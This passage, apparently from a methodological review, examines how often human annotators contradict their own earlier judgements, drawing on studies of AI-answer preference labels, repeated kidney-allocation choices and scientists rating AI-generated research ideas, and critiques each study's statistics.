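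Annotators applied about as many labels in the second round as in the first (1,816 against 1,821), but they used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often. Random inconsistency would add and remove each label at similar rates, leaving its total roughly the same. This shift looks more like drift, which Markiewicz and colleagues attribute to annotators learning to tell similar techniques apart.

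### Repeated judgements of AI answers

There is much less evidence on preference labels themselves. The 68% agreement after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is based on 75 judgements, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79%. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, but the interval for this 15-point gap runs from about −7 to 37 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Both intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 75 judgements came from 75 people rather than ten.

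The pairs may have been easier than usual to tell apart. For each participant, the researchers started with 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 in which an AI evaluator found the most substantial differences due to the participant's personal notes. Agreement might be lower on two ordinary answers from the same model. Because the result for slight preferences was weak, the researchers left those choices out when they tested their reward model, which left 291 clear ones. This made the test cleaner, but the reported accuracy of 72.8% applies only to the comparisons people found easy.

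In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight annotators each judged three pairs of AI answers a second time, giving 24 repeat ratings for each of three questions. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 cases for overall similarity (67%), 18 for similarity of form (75%) and 19 for similarity of meaning (79%). These rates are close to those in the other studies, although the annotators seem more consistent because no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale.

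The conditions also favoured consistency. The repeats came in the same round of the survey, with as few as 12 other items in between, so the study didn't measure consistency over days or weeks. The annotators were judging how alike two answers were, which may be easier than deciding which one they would rather receive. None of the 24 repeats showed a large change, but large changes could happen up to about 12% of the time and still be absent from a sample this small.

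The measured contradiction rate also depends on how a study scores repeated judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counted a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a contradiction, but a change from "much better" to "slightly better" as agreement, although both are one step on the scale.

### Why close calls flip most

For a person who picks A over B with probability p, the previous section's formula for repeat agreement can also be written as:

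repeat agreement = ½ + ½(2p − 1)²

Because of the square, a weak preference raises the repeat rate only slightly. Someone who picks A 60% of the time will repeat their answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. Someone who picks A 90% of the time will repeat their answer 82% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula relates repeat agreement to the difference in scores. If A leads by 1, repeat agreement is 61%. A lead of 2 gives 79% and a lead of 3 gives 91%. The 59% repeat agreement for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore implies a typical lead of about 0.9, and the 74% for strong ones implies about 1.7. These estimates are rough because the study let people answer "about the same", and the formula has no such option.

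Real changes of taste also affect close calls most. Suppose an annotator grows less patient with long answers, so that every long answer's score drops by half a point relative to the shorter answer's. A long answer that led by 0.3 now trails by 0.2, and the annotator picks it 45% of the time instead of 57%. One that led by 2 still leads by 1.5, and the annotator picks it 82% of the time instead of 88%. A high rate of reversals among close calls is therefore to be expected whether annotators are inconsistent or their tastes have changed.

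Other studies fit this account. In the hate-speech experiment, individuals tended to contradict themselves on the same texts that divided the annotators (correlation 0.62). Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked people what made comparing two machine translations difficult. The participants said it was difficult when the translations were similar, or similarly bad.

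### Ratings against comparisons

Kreutzer and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether people are more consistent when they compare two outputs or when they rate each one separately. Fourteen students chose the better translation in each of 400 pairs, or said they had no preference, and 16 others rated the same 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Both groups judged a quarter of the material twice.

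Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for ratings. The difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much within each group. Agreement between annotators was about the same for both methods (0.24 and 0.23). It rose to 0.28 for ratings after Kreutzer and colleagues adjusted for each person's tendency to rate high or low, a correction that has no equivalent for comparisons. When they trained models to predict translation quality, ratings worked better than comparisons. So even if people repeat comparisons more reliably, comparisons may not produce better training data.

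A raw percentage can make ratings look worse than they are. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers rate how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were, from −4 to 4, and then rate them again minutes to days later. The second rating was identical 63% of the time, which is below the 68% for choices between AI answers. But chance agreement on nine equally popular options is only 11%. For the AI answers it is about 41%, given that participants called 18% of all pairs a tie. The chance-corrected figures are then about 0.58 for the words and 0.46 for the answers, which reverses the order. (This doesn't prove that ratings are steadier, since judging one word is simpler than judging two long answers.)

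Many changes in ratings are also harmless because they don't change which answer the annotator prefers. For example, an annotator who rates two answers 7 and 4 in January, then 6 and 5 in June, has changed both ratings but still prefers the first answer. If the ratings had started at 6 and 5, lowering the first by one point and raising the second by one would have reversed the preference.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad recommend a third method, best–worst scaling. The annotator sees four items and picks the most positive and the most negative. Those two choices determine the order of five of the six pairs, because the best item beats the other three and the two middle items both beat the worst. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

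Researchers tested the reliability of best–worst scaling and ratings by splitting the annotations for 3,207 terms into random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many annotations. Its advantage was largest for awkward phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

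These figures measure whether two sets of annotations collected in the same period produce the same ranking. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked people to repeat their ratings but didn't report repeats of the best–worst choices, so we don't know whether one person would pick the same best and worst items a month later. They also matched the methods by number of annotations rather than by effort, although a best–worst choice takes longer because it involves reading four items instead of one.

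### Does a longer interval mean less agreement?

Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that compare different intervals between labels, and both report more contradictions at longer intervals. In one, a rating experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, people changed 37% of their ratings overall, by an average of 1.27 points, and the proportion they changed rose over the few days the experiment covered.

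Memory could explain some of that rise, since workers are more likely to recall a rating from ten minutes ago than one from two days ago. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also don't say they assigned the intervals at random. If the intervals depended on workers' own schedules, the workers who re-rated items after long intervals may differ from those who did so after short ones.

The second paper, *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010), covers a longer period. Annotators linked each Chinese character in a text to the English words that translated it. Repeat agreement, measured by F-score, was 98.2% after one week, 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month. The F-score here combines the share of new links that match old ones with the share of old links that reappear.

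This task has detailed written rules, so agreement starts far higher than it would for preferences. Agreement might fall because annotators forget the rules. Li and colleagues don't say how many annotators or sentences they used. If they used the same four news articles as in their other checks, the drop between one week and two would be about eight links. The drop over the whole period is harder to dismiss because disagreement roughly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.5%.

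The hate-speech study, however, found no further fall in agreement between two and eight weeks. Together with the early rise in contradictions that Kiritchenko and Mohammad saw, this suggests that agreement falls over the first days and then levels off. If that were generally true, a developer could measure repeat agreement once, after two weeks, and assume the result holds for much older labels.

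The word-alignment results in the study by Li and colleagues don't fit a model in which agreement approaches a plateau and the remaining distance halves every two days. Under that model, agreement should fall about a tenth as much between two weeks and a month as between one week and two. It fell more than twice as much (2.6 points against 1.1). The decline was almost linear, at about 1.1 points a week throughout. A plateau might begin after a month, but these figures show no sign of one.

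The flat stretch in the hate-speech study isn't strong evidence for a plateau either. It consists of 22 people with one interval each, and their repeat agreement had a standard deviation of 15.7 points. If 11 of them had come back early and 11 late, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 14 points, or nearly 10 without the annotator who scored 20%. A loss of 1.1 points a week, as in word alignment, would add up to less than 7 points between the second week and the eighth, so the study could easily have missed it. Abercrombie and colleagues note that they had few data points, but they still take the result as support for a two-week gap before asking again.

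The hate-speech study also has no repeats from the first day, so it can't show an early fall. The supposed curve combines that study's flat results with a decline measured in different people doing a different task. Comparing the studies by interval doesn't show the curve either.

| Study | Repeated judgement | Interval | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of AI answers, 5 points | Same survey round | 67–79% |
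| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Sentiment of a term, 9 points | Minutes to days | 63% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choice between AI answers | 3 days | 68% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, four tasks | 2 or 3 labels | 2 weeks | 74% |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | Any of 20 labels | 2 to 4 weeks | 65% of labels kept |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, hate speech | 2 labels | 2 to 8 weeks | 74.5% |

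The intervals get longer from top to bottom, but the percentages don't steadily rise or fall. Differences between the tasks are large enough to hide a moderate effect of time, so only a study that varies the interval within one task can detect it. The kidney-allocation study does this for moral choices, over a period of at most two weeks.

There is almost no evidence on intervals longer than two months. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa for the functions was between 0.17 and 0.29, which is very low, especially as the expert had invented the categories. Kappa for where the segments began was higher, between 0.47 and 0.73 over the same intervals, so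 elapsed time alone can't explain the poor result for functions. The study has only one human reader, and without a repeat from the same week it can't show whether time contributed at all.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 between different annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, and lower agreement in batches where they worked further apart. Nobody labelled a tweet twice, so the result can't show whether individual annotators' judgements changed over time. Agreement that close to perfect on sentiment might mean that the annotators were working side by side. The widest time gaps also came in the later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, which could have lowered agreement by itself.

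For preference labels on AI answers, the only interval with data here is three days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 75 repeated judgements at that interval. Reliably distinguishing 74% agreement from 70% would take about 2,000 repeated judgements at each of two intervals, even if every judgement were independent.

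## A two-week study of choices between kidney patients

In the kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, participants chose between the same pairs of hypothetical patients up to ten times, sometimes minutes apart and sometimes days apart. The study therefore has much of what the studies of AI answers lack, and its task has the same form as a preference comparison between chatbot answers.

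The researchers recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and invited them to five sessions, up to three days apart. In every session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in each session, and nearly all the others were random combinations of features. Sessions took 22 minutes on average and were about 45 hours apart. People who finished all five took a little over eight days on average, so most of the intervals are much shorter than two weeks.

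The table shows one of the easy repeated pairs and one of the hard ones.

| Feature | Easy pair, A | Easy pair, B | Hard pair, A | Hard pair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
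| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easy pair, patient A's only advantage is gaining more years of life. In the hard pair, A has waited longer, could work more, has no violent past and has a normal weight. B has more dependents, would gain more years of life, doesn't drink and is slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

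### How often the answers changed

Keswani and colleagues call the patient a participant chose at least half the time the dominant response to that pair. Response stability is the share of presentations on which the participant gave it:

RS = times the participant chose the dominant response / times the participant saw the pair

RS ranges from 0.5 to 1, and 1 − RS is the share of answers that differed from the participant's usual choice. This share averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and was lowest for the two easy pairs.

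These figures are lower than the 26% of labels that annotators changed after two weeks in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, but they measure how often someone departs from their usual choice, not how often two of their answers differ. Someone who picks A five times out of six departs from their usual choice 17% of the time, but two of their six answers drawn at random will differ a third of the time. In general, two answers differ more often than 1 − RS, up to twice as often, so the 6–20% corresponds to a contradiction rate of up to 12–40%.

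Even someone who tossed a coin every time would get an average 1 − RS of only 34% after three sessions, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by luck. So 20% is more than half the value expected from random choices.

Drop-out probably makes the results look even better, because the published figures cover only the 404 people (29% of those recruited) who had at least three valid sessions.

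An overlapping team had found similar rates earlier. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reported two studies of kidney choices, one with simple scenarios and one with more complicated ones, each with fewer than 50 people. Participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios about 10–18% of the time. The spread around these averages was 14 to 15 points, so some people must have changed their answers far more than others. With so few participants, the team could do little to examine how the changes would affect a model trained on the answers.

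Other kinds of moral judgement change at broadly similar rates. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing someone, and to rate them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and another 11% moved onto or off it.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in their study aren't just random noise. People's answers were less stable when their apparent priorities made the pair a close call, when they used more features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. However, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that random inconsistency would also produce more changes on close calls, even if nobody changed their mind.

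The researchers could have used the repeats within each session as a baseline for the changes between sessions, but they don't report this comparison in the paper or its appendix. The 6–20% figure combines within-session and between-session comparisons. For someone with five sessions, only 5 of the 45 possible comparisons between two answers to the same pair fall within a session.

Anyone can still do this analysis, because Keswani and colleagues have published their data. Together, the 404 participants should have produced almost 10,000 same-session repeats, before exclusions of answers with unusual response times. That is far more than in any of the repeat studies of AI answers.

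### Models fitted to each session

The study's evidence about elapsed time comes from a less direct measure. For each participant and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicts the person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and calculated model stability:

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

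This is Cohen's kappa applied to the two models' predictions, with p_obs as the observed agreement and p_exp as the agreement expected by chance.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12. (The paper's running text mistakenly calls the correlation positive, but its sign, the plot's caption and the interpretation all indicate that it is negative.) The relationship is weak, and differences in the interval account for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. It is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though, because 0.12 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero even if we count only the 404 people as independent, and not their thousands of pairs of sessions.

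But practice could produce this correlation without any decay. Suppose participants worked out their priorities during the first session and never changed them. Agreement would then be lower only in comparisons involving that session, which also tend to span longer intervals. For someone who completed all five sessions, the first is on average 2.5 sessions away from the others, while the other four are on average 1.7 sessions apart from each other. Repeating the analysis without the first session would be a simple way to test this, but the paper doesn't include that analysis.

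People seem to settle into a task like this. In one experiment in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), participants made 22 choices involving risk. The preferences estimated from the first 11 choices differed from those estimated from the last 11, and the later choices were slightly more consistent, even though participants made them all on the same day. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that people learn from repeating choices, even without feedback. By the fifth time they chose from the same menus, the vast majority made at most one choice that looked like a mistake.

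The session models are also noisy, because each estimates the weights of eight features from only 60 answers. Suppose a participant uses the same weights in every session and picks the patient those weights favour 84% of the time. By the usual large-sample approximation, models fitted to two separate sets of 60 answers would still predict different choices for about one new pair in seven, so model stability would be only about 0.71 even though the participant's priorities never changed.

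This noise affects short and long intervals alike, so it can't explain why agreement fell as the interval grew. But it does weaken the correlation, so the link between time and real changes in people's priorities could be stronger than the measured correlation of −0.12.

A linear model may also misdescribe how people choose. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes participants in kidney-allocation research who cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient. A linear model cannot represent a threshold like "any dependents", so its weights may change when it is fitted to a new random set of pairs, even though the person has followed the same rule throughout.

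Drop-out could also distort the correlation, because the longest intervals come mainly from the 132 people who completed all five sessions. If these people were more consistent than those who dropped out, agreement would appear to fall less than it really did.

### Four patterns of change

To find out how people changed, Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median on each of the two measures, which gave four groups.

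| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, then on fewer |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept reweighting them |

Entropy measures how many features a person relied on. It is calculated as −Σ w ln w, where w is each feature's share of the total importance in a session's model. It is 0 when one feature decides everything and 2.08 when all eight matter equally. In both groups with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session, and the most important feature's weight increased.

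Keswani and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may have occurred because participants learned what mattered most to them, or because they grew tired and began to ignore the rest. Whether a system should follow the earlier or later choices depends partly on which explanation is right. After the last session, participants with stable answers said that more features mattered than their choices reflected. They may have cut corners without noticing, or overstated how much they considered.

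The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models come closest to showing inconsistency without drift. They seem to have weighed many features in much the same way each time, but their individual answers varied around that weighting.

The evidence that the largest group reweighted the features is weaker than it looks. It rests on a measure called model shift, which adds up the squared changes in the features' importance from each session to the next. In this group, model shift had a correlation of 0.74 with session number. But a running total of squares can never fall, so it would also rise for someone whose fitted weights only varied randomly around a fixed value, as weights estimated from 60 noisy answers will. A better test would be whether the weights in session 5 are further from those in session 1 than from those in session 4. The researchers acknowledge that people in this group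 may have been answering more randomly. The group also spent less time on each pair than the people with unstable answers but stable models.

The sorting may depend partly on drop-out. The researchers ranked people by the sum of their model stability over consecutive sessions. That sum has two terms for someone with three sessions and four for someone with five, so people who left early would tend to look unstable. The researchers don't mention adjusting for this.

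### Predicting later choices

Less stable participants' answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The network based on the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one, and the other network gave similar results. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled. Its gap was only 5 points, but its error rate was higher in every group than that of the networks trained on individuals.

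A pooled model also makes mistakes on people who consistently disagree with the majority. This narrows the difference between the groups, so the smaller gap isn't a sign that pooling protects against unstable preferences. The pooled model's error rate was 3 points higher for the most stable group than for the two middle groups.

The 16-point gap also doesn't show that the labels had become outdated. If someone randomly departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences will be wrong 20% of the time. The researchers grouped people by how much their answers varied, so some gap was almost inevitable.

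They tested the effect of time separately by training the Bradley–Terry network on one session and testing it on later ones. In the least stable group, the error rate of the models trained on sessions 1, 3 and 4 rose significantly with the number of queries since training. For session 2, the rise was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The table shows the error rates implied by the regression in the appendix, assuming natural logarithms.

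| Training session | Test sessions | Error around the 10th query | Error at the last query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 26% | 29% |
| 4 | 5 only | 25% | 29% |

The increases are small, and the bottom row suggests that the passage of days didn't cause them. The researchers tested the session 4 models only on session 5, so the whole 4-point rise happened within one session of about 22 minutes. For the other type of network, the rise was about 7 points. Preferences that change over days would raise the error rate between sessions, not within one.

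Tiredness is one possible cause, but the evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), participants repeated decisions about giving to others, and their choices didn't become less consistent as the experiment went on. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) reanalysed three well-known experiments and found that performance changed with time on task, but the size and direction of the change varied from person to person.

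The statistical tests may also overstate how certain the increases are. Keswani and colleagues calculated error rates over batches of ten consecutive queries. For the session 4 models, at most 132 people answered 60 queries each, enough for fewer than 800 separate batches, but the regression has 6,117 observations. The batches therefore seem to overlap and count most answers about ten times. Correcting for this would divide the t-statistics by about three, so the three significant ones, between 5.9 and 7.2, would fall to around 2, on the edge of significance.

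Comparing answers from the same point in different sessions would remove the effect of time within a session. For example, researchers could train a model on session 1 and compare its errors on the first ten queries of session 2 with those on the first ten of session 5, about six days later. But by session 5 the participants had judged 240 pairs, so practice could still explain a difference. To separate practice from time, researchers would have to give everyone the same first session and then randomly assign them to return for the second after a day, a week or a month.

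## Scientists rating the same research idea twice

Zhang and colleagues left a longer gap than the kidney study, a median of 23 days, and had people judge something closer to a chatbot's answers. In each of two waves, 63 active researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human idea, the anchor, taken from a published paper close to the participant's field. An AI model had summarised the anchor in the same format as the other ideas so that it wouldn't stand out.

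Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10. They also rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, each with three or four levels.

### How far the scores moved

The anchor's overall score had an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.586, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. The changes in score between waves had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If those changes roughly follow a bell curve, more than a third of the scientists changed their score for the same idea by at least two points out of ten. The minimal detectable change was 4.39 points, so even a scientist whose score went from 4 to 8 might not have changed their mind.

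Each scientist rated only one anchor, which makes the ICC hard to interpret. Low ratings in both waves raise it, whether they come from a harsh scientist or a weak idea. The ICC of 0.586 therefore partly reflects how consistently harsh or generous each scientist is, as well as how reliably scientists can tell a good idea from a bad one.

There is little to compare it with. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that research on the reliability of grant reviewing has mostly measured agreement between reviewers. It cites seven earlier studies with ICCs from 0.00 to 0.50, though several covered only a narrow range of applications, which lowers the ICC.

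Repeat agreement also varied across the eight criteria. Weighted kappa was about 0.6 for originality and for social acceptability, but only 0.28 for clarity. The clarity figure may be low because an AI model had put every idea into the same tidy format. If nearly all the anchors got the top mark for clarity, kappa would be low even if few scientists changed their rating.

On average, the anchor's score rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). The scientists may have become more generous, but chance could also explain the rise. A few people have a large influence on the average. When Zhang and colleagues removed the participant whose score had changed most, the average rise fell to 0.31, which implies that this person had raised their score by eight or nine points. When they also removed two people who, by the same arithmetic, had lowered their scores by about five points each, the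 average rise increased to 0.48. The rise was statistically significant only in that version of the analysis (p = 0.036).

Removing four of these people also raised the ICC to 0.74. But the figure for all 63 is better, because a study of how much people change their scores shouldn't leave out those who changed them most unless there is separate evidence that they were careless.

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the length of the gap between ratings affected the rise. Their regression estimates that the rise changed by −0.14 points for each standard deviation increase in the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale (95% interval about −0.55 to 0.27). This tests for drift but not for decay, because large rises and falls after a long gap could cancel out in the average.

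Testing for decay would mean checking whether changes, in either direction, were larger after longer intervals. The survey responses are public, so anyone can try this. But 63 people are too few to distinguish a correlation as weak as the −0.12 in the kidney study from chance. The survey also has no same-day repeats to serve as a baseline.

### Moving standards and changing priorities

A scientist may score the same idea higher the second time because their standard has changed and they now score every idea higher, or because their priorities have changed and they now care more about what this idea does well. Health researchers face the same problem when patients rate their own quality of life before and after treatment. Following a 1999 definition by Sprangers and Schwartz, *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* uses the term recalibration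 for a change in someone's internal standard and reprioritization for a change in how important each component is to them.

A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose a scientist's overall score is:

score = b + w₁ × originality + w₂ × feasibility

When a scientist's standard shifts, b changes, and when their priorities shift, the weights w₁ and w₂ change. For example, suppose b = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and three ideas are each scored from 1 to 4 on each criterion.

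| Idea | Originality | Feasibility | First score | Standard moves (b = 2.5) | Priorities change (w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4 | 1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Practical | 2 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Anchor | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

When the scoring standard shifts, every score, including the anchor's, rises by half a point, and the bold idea stays ahead of the practical one. Subtracting the anchor's rise from the other scores corrects them completely. When the priorities change, the practical idea overtakes the bold one but the anchor's score stays at 6.5, so a researcher who looked only at the anchor would wrongly conclude that the judgements hadn't changed.

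Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scientists' priorities had changed by fitting a regression that predicts the overall score from the eight criteria, using all the ideas in both waves. Applicability (how clearly the idea addresses the stated problem) and clarity had the largest weights, at 0.55 each. Originality had a weight of 0.44, and paradigm-relatedness (how far an idea departs from established approaches) had a weight of only 0.02. None of the weights changed significantly between the waves, though the smallest p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.071. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scientists changed how generously they scored but kept the same priorities.

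The regression could easily have missed a moderate change in priorities. The standard error of originality's weight was 0.073. A change between waves is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error would be roughly 0.10 to 0.15, depending on how the researchers set up the model. A change of 0.2, nearly half of originality's weight, would have had, at best, about an even chance of being detected.

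These weights are also averages for the whole group, so opposite changes in different people could cancel out. The kidney study could fit a separate model to each person, but here each person rated only seven ideas per wave, too few to estimate eight weights.

Even a significant change in a weight could have another explanation. Participants gave both the overall scores and the marks on each criterion, and their standards for either could change. For example, someone who has read a dozen AI-generated ideas may become stricter about what counts as original. The relationship between their originality marks and their overall scores could then change, even though they value originality as much as before. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes a similar difficulty in health research, where apparent reprioritization may be a form of recalibration, or vice versa.

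If a scientist's ratings change only because their standard shifts, asking which of two ideas is better avoids the problem. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 such votes from 105 experts on pairs of AI-generated ideas. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. This figure measures agreement between experts, so it's still unclear whether each expert would make the same choice a month later.

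### An evaluator tuned to the first wave

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ratings from the first wave could help an AI system choose better ideas for the second. For each participant, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 100 candidate ideas by combining a recent paper by the participant (or by their adviser, for students, postdocs and staff) with a highly cited one. Another AI program, the evaluator, scored each candidate on the eight criteria and calculated a weighted total. In the first wave, the researchers chose the weights themselves and gave half of the total weight to originality and paradigm-relatedness. The six ideas in each participant's survey were the top three that drew on a paper from their own department and the top three that drew on one from another department.

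After the first wave, the researchers tuned the evaluator to the ratings from 41 faculty members. They adjusted its marks on each criterion to match the human marks, then fitted new weights to predict the overall scores. They used the tuned evaluator to pick six ideas for the second wave from the same 100 candidates. There was good reason to expect better ideas this time, because the original weights had put a quarter of the total on paradigm-relatedness, which the faculty members seemed to ignore.

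On first-wave ideas held out from the tuning, the evaluator's prediction error was 1.86, versus 15.35 for a version that weighted all criteria equally. Much of this improvement may come from matching the ten-point scale people used. Each criterion has a maximum mark of three or four, so an equal-weighted average can't exceed 3.75 and would be far off for any idea that people scored at 6 or 7.

The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the unchanged anchor's score rose by 0.44 over the same period. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for each participant's change on the anchor, the average gain was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They call the gains from tuning transient and conclude that accounting for drift removed them.

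The data don't show that a gain vanished. The interval includes both the full original gain of 0.29 and a loss of three quarters of a point, so the results fit a modest improvement, no improvement or a modest decline. They also can't show that a gain was temporary, because that would take at least two rounds of ratings and people rated the tuned evaluator's choices only once.

A more direct test of whether the first-wave ratings had gone out of date would be to compare how accurately the tuned evaluator predicts second-wave scores and held-out first-wave scores. If people's standards or priorities had changed, its predictions should be less accurate for the second wave. This comparison would need some care, because the second wave contains only ideas that the evaluator had picked as the best.

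The case for including a control holds up better. Without the anchor, tuning the system would have been the obvious explanation for the 0.29-point rise. But the anchor was an unchanged idea, and its score rose by at least as much, so the rise alone is poor evidence that tuning worked, whether the anchor's score moved because of drift or luck. The finding that individual scores are unstable also doesn't depend on the disputed average. A single scientist's rating of a single idea is a rough measurement even if the group hasn't shifted.

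### The noise that one anchor adds

The corrected result is so imprecise mainly because the correction relies on one idea per person. With a standard deviation of 2.24 points across 63 people, the standard error of the anchor's average change is:

2.24 / √63 = 0.28

The corrected change has a standard error of about 0.31. If errors on the anchor and the AI ideas are independent, their squared standard errors add up, and the anchor accounts for roughly 86% of the total. The AI ideas contribute a standard error of only about 0.12, because each person rated six of them per wave and the errors partly cancelled out. By this estimate, the uncorrected gain of 0.29 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.52. (The interval would be wider if some people became more generous and others less, since that would affect all six of a person's ratings together.)

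Using more anchors would reduce the share of the noise that comes from them. The table assumes that every anchor is as noisy as the one in the study and that the anchors' errors are independent.

| Anchors per person | Standard error from anchors | Standard error of corrected change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | ±0.61 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | ±0.46 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | ±0.40 |
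| 6 | 0.12 | 0.16 | ±0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | ±0.29 |

Even with ten anchors, the margin of error would be about as large as the gain the researchers were trying to verify. To reduce it further, they would need more people or more AI ideas.

With few anchors, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. It removes the bias from a changing standard but adds noise, so on average it helps only if the real shift is larger than the anchor's standard error, which is 0.28 points in this study. The measured shift was 0.44, but the real one could well be smaller than 0.28. With six anchors, the correction would help on average for any shift above about 0.12.

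Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more anchors would have helped. They gave each person only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes, and they suggest that a shorter format for the ideas could make room for more. They also argue that having 63 distinct anchors across the study makes the group result robust. But there must have been fewer than 63, because students, postdocs and staff received the same ideas as their adviser. And the standard error of 0.28 already includes the benefit of averaging over 63 people. Exam programmes are more thorough, and commonly take a whole set of responses from an earlier occasion and score it again later (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*).

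The study may already contain some extra anchors. The tuned evaluator chose from the same 100 candidates as before, and some of its choices had already appeared in the first wave, so the same people rated those ideas twice. Without the repeated ideas, the gain before correction rose from 0.29 to 0.57, and the corrected gain rose to 0.12 (p = 0.70). If every idea counts equally in both averages, the repeated ones must have gained less than 0.29. If they also made up half of the AI ideas, they gained only about 0.01.

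That would be a smaller shift than the 0.44 on the human-written anchor. Perhaps the scientists became more generous towards the human idea but not towards the AI ones, or perhaps the rise in the anchor's rating was mostly noise. Analysing the repeated AI ideas as anchors would help settle this at no extra cost.

An experiment could also avoid the need for a correction. Zhang and colleagues propose a second wave that mixes ideas chosen by the tuned evaluator, an untuned one and one deliberately tuned the wrong way. Because participants would rate all of them in the same session, a change in their standard since the first wave would affect each group equally and cancel out. If the tuned evaluator had chosen three of the six AI ideas in the second wave and the untuned one the other three, the 95% margin on the difference would have been about ±0.33. This assumes the same error per rating and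 ignores real differences in quality within each group. Six anchors would give the same precision, but this design would make the survey no longer than the one the scientists filled in.

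## Why judgements change

A scientist who scores the same research idea 4 one month and 7 the next might have had no firm opinion either time, learned from the first round what to look for, been tired, or seen other ideas in between that made this one look better. We can't identify the cause from the two scores alone, but each cause would produce a different pattern in repeated labels, so the right data could distinguish them.

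### No settled preference

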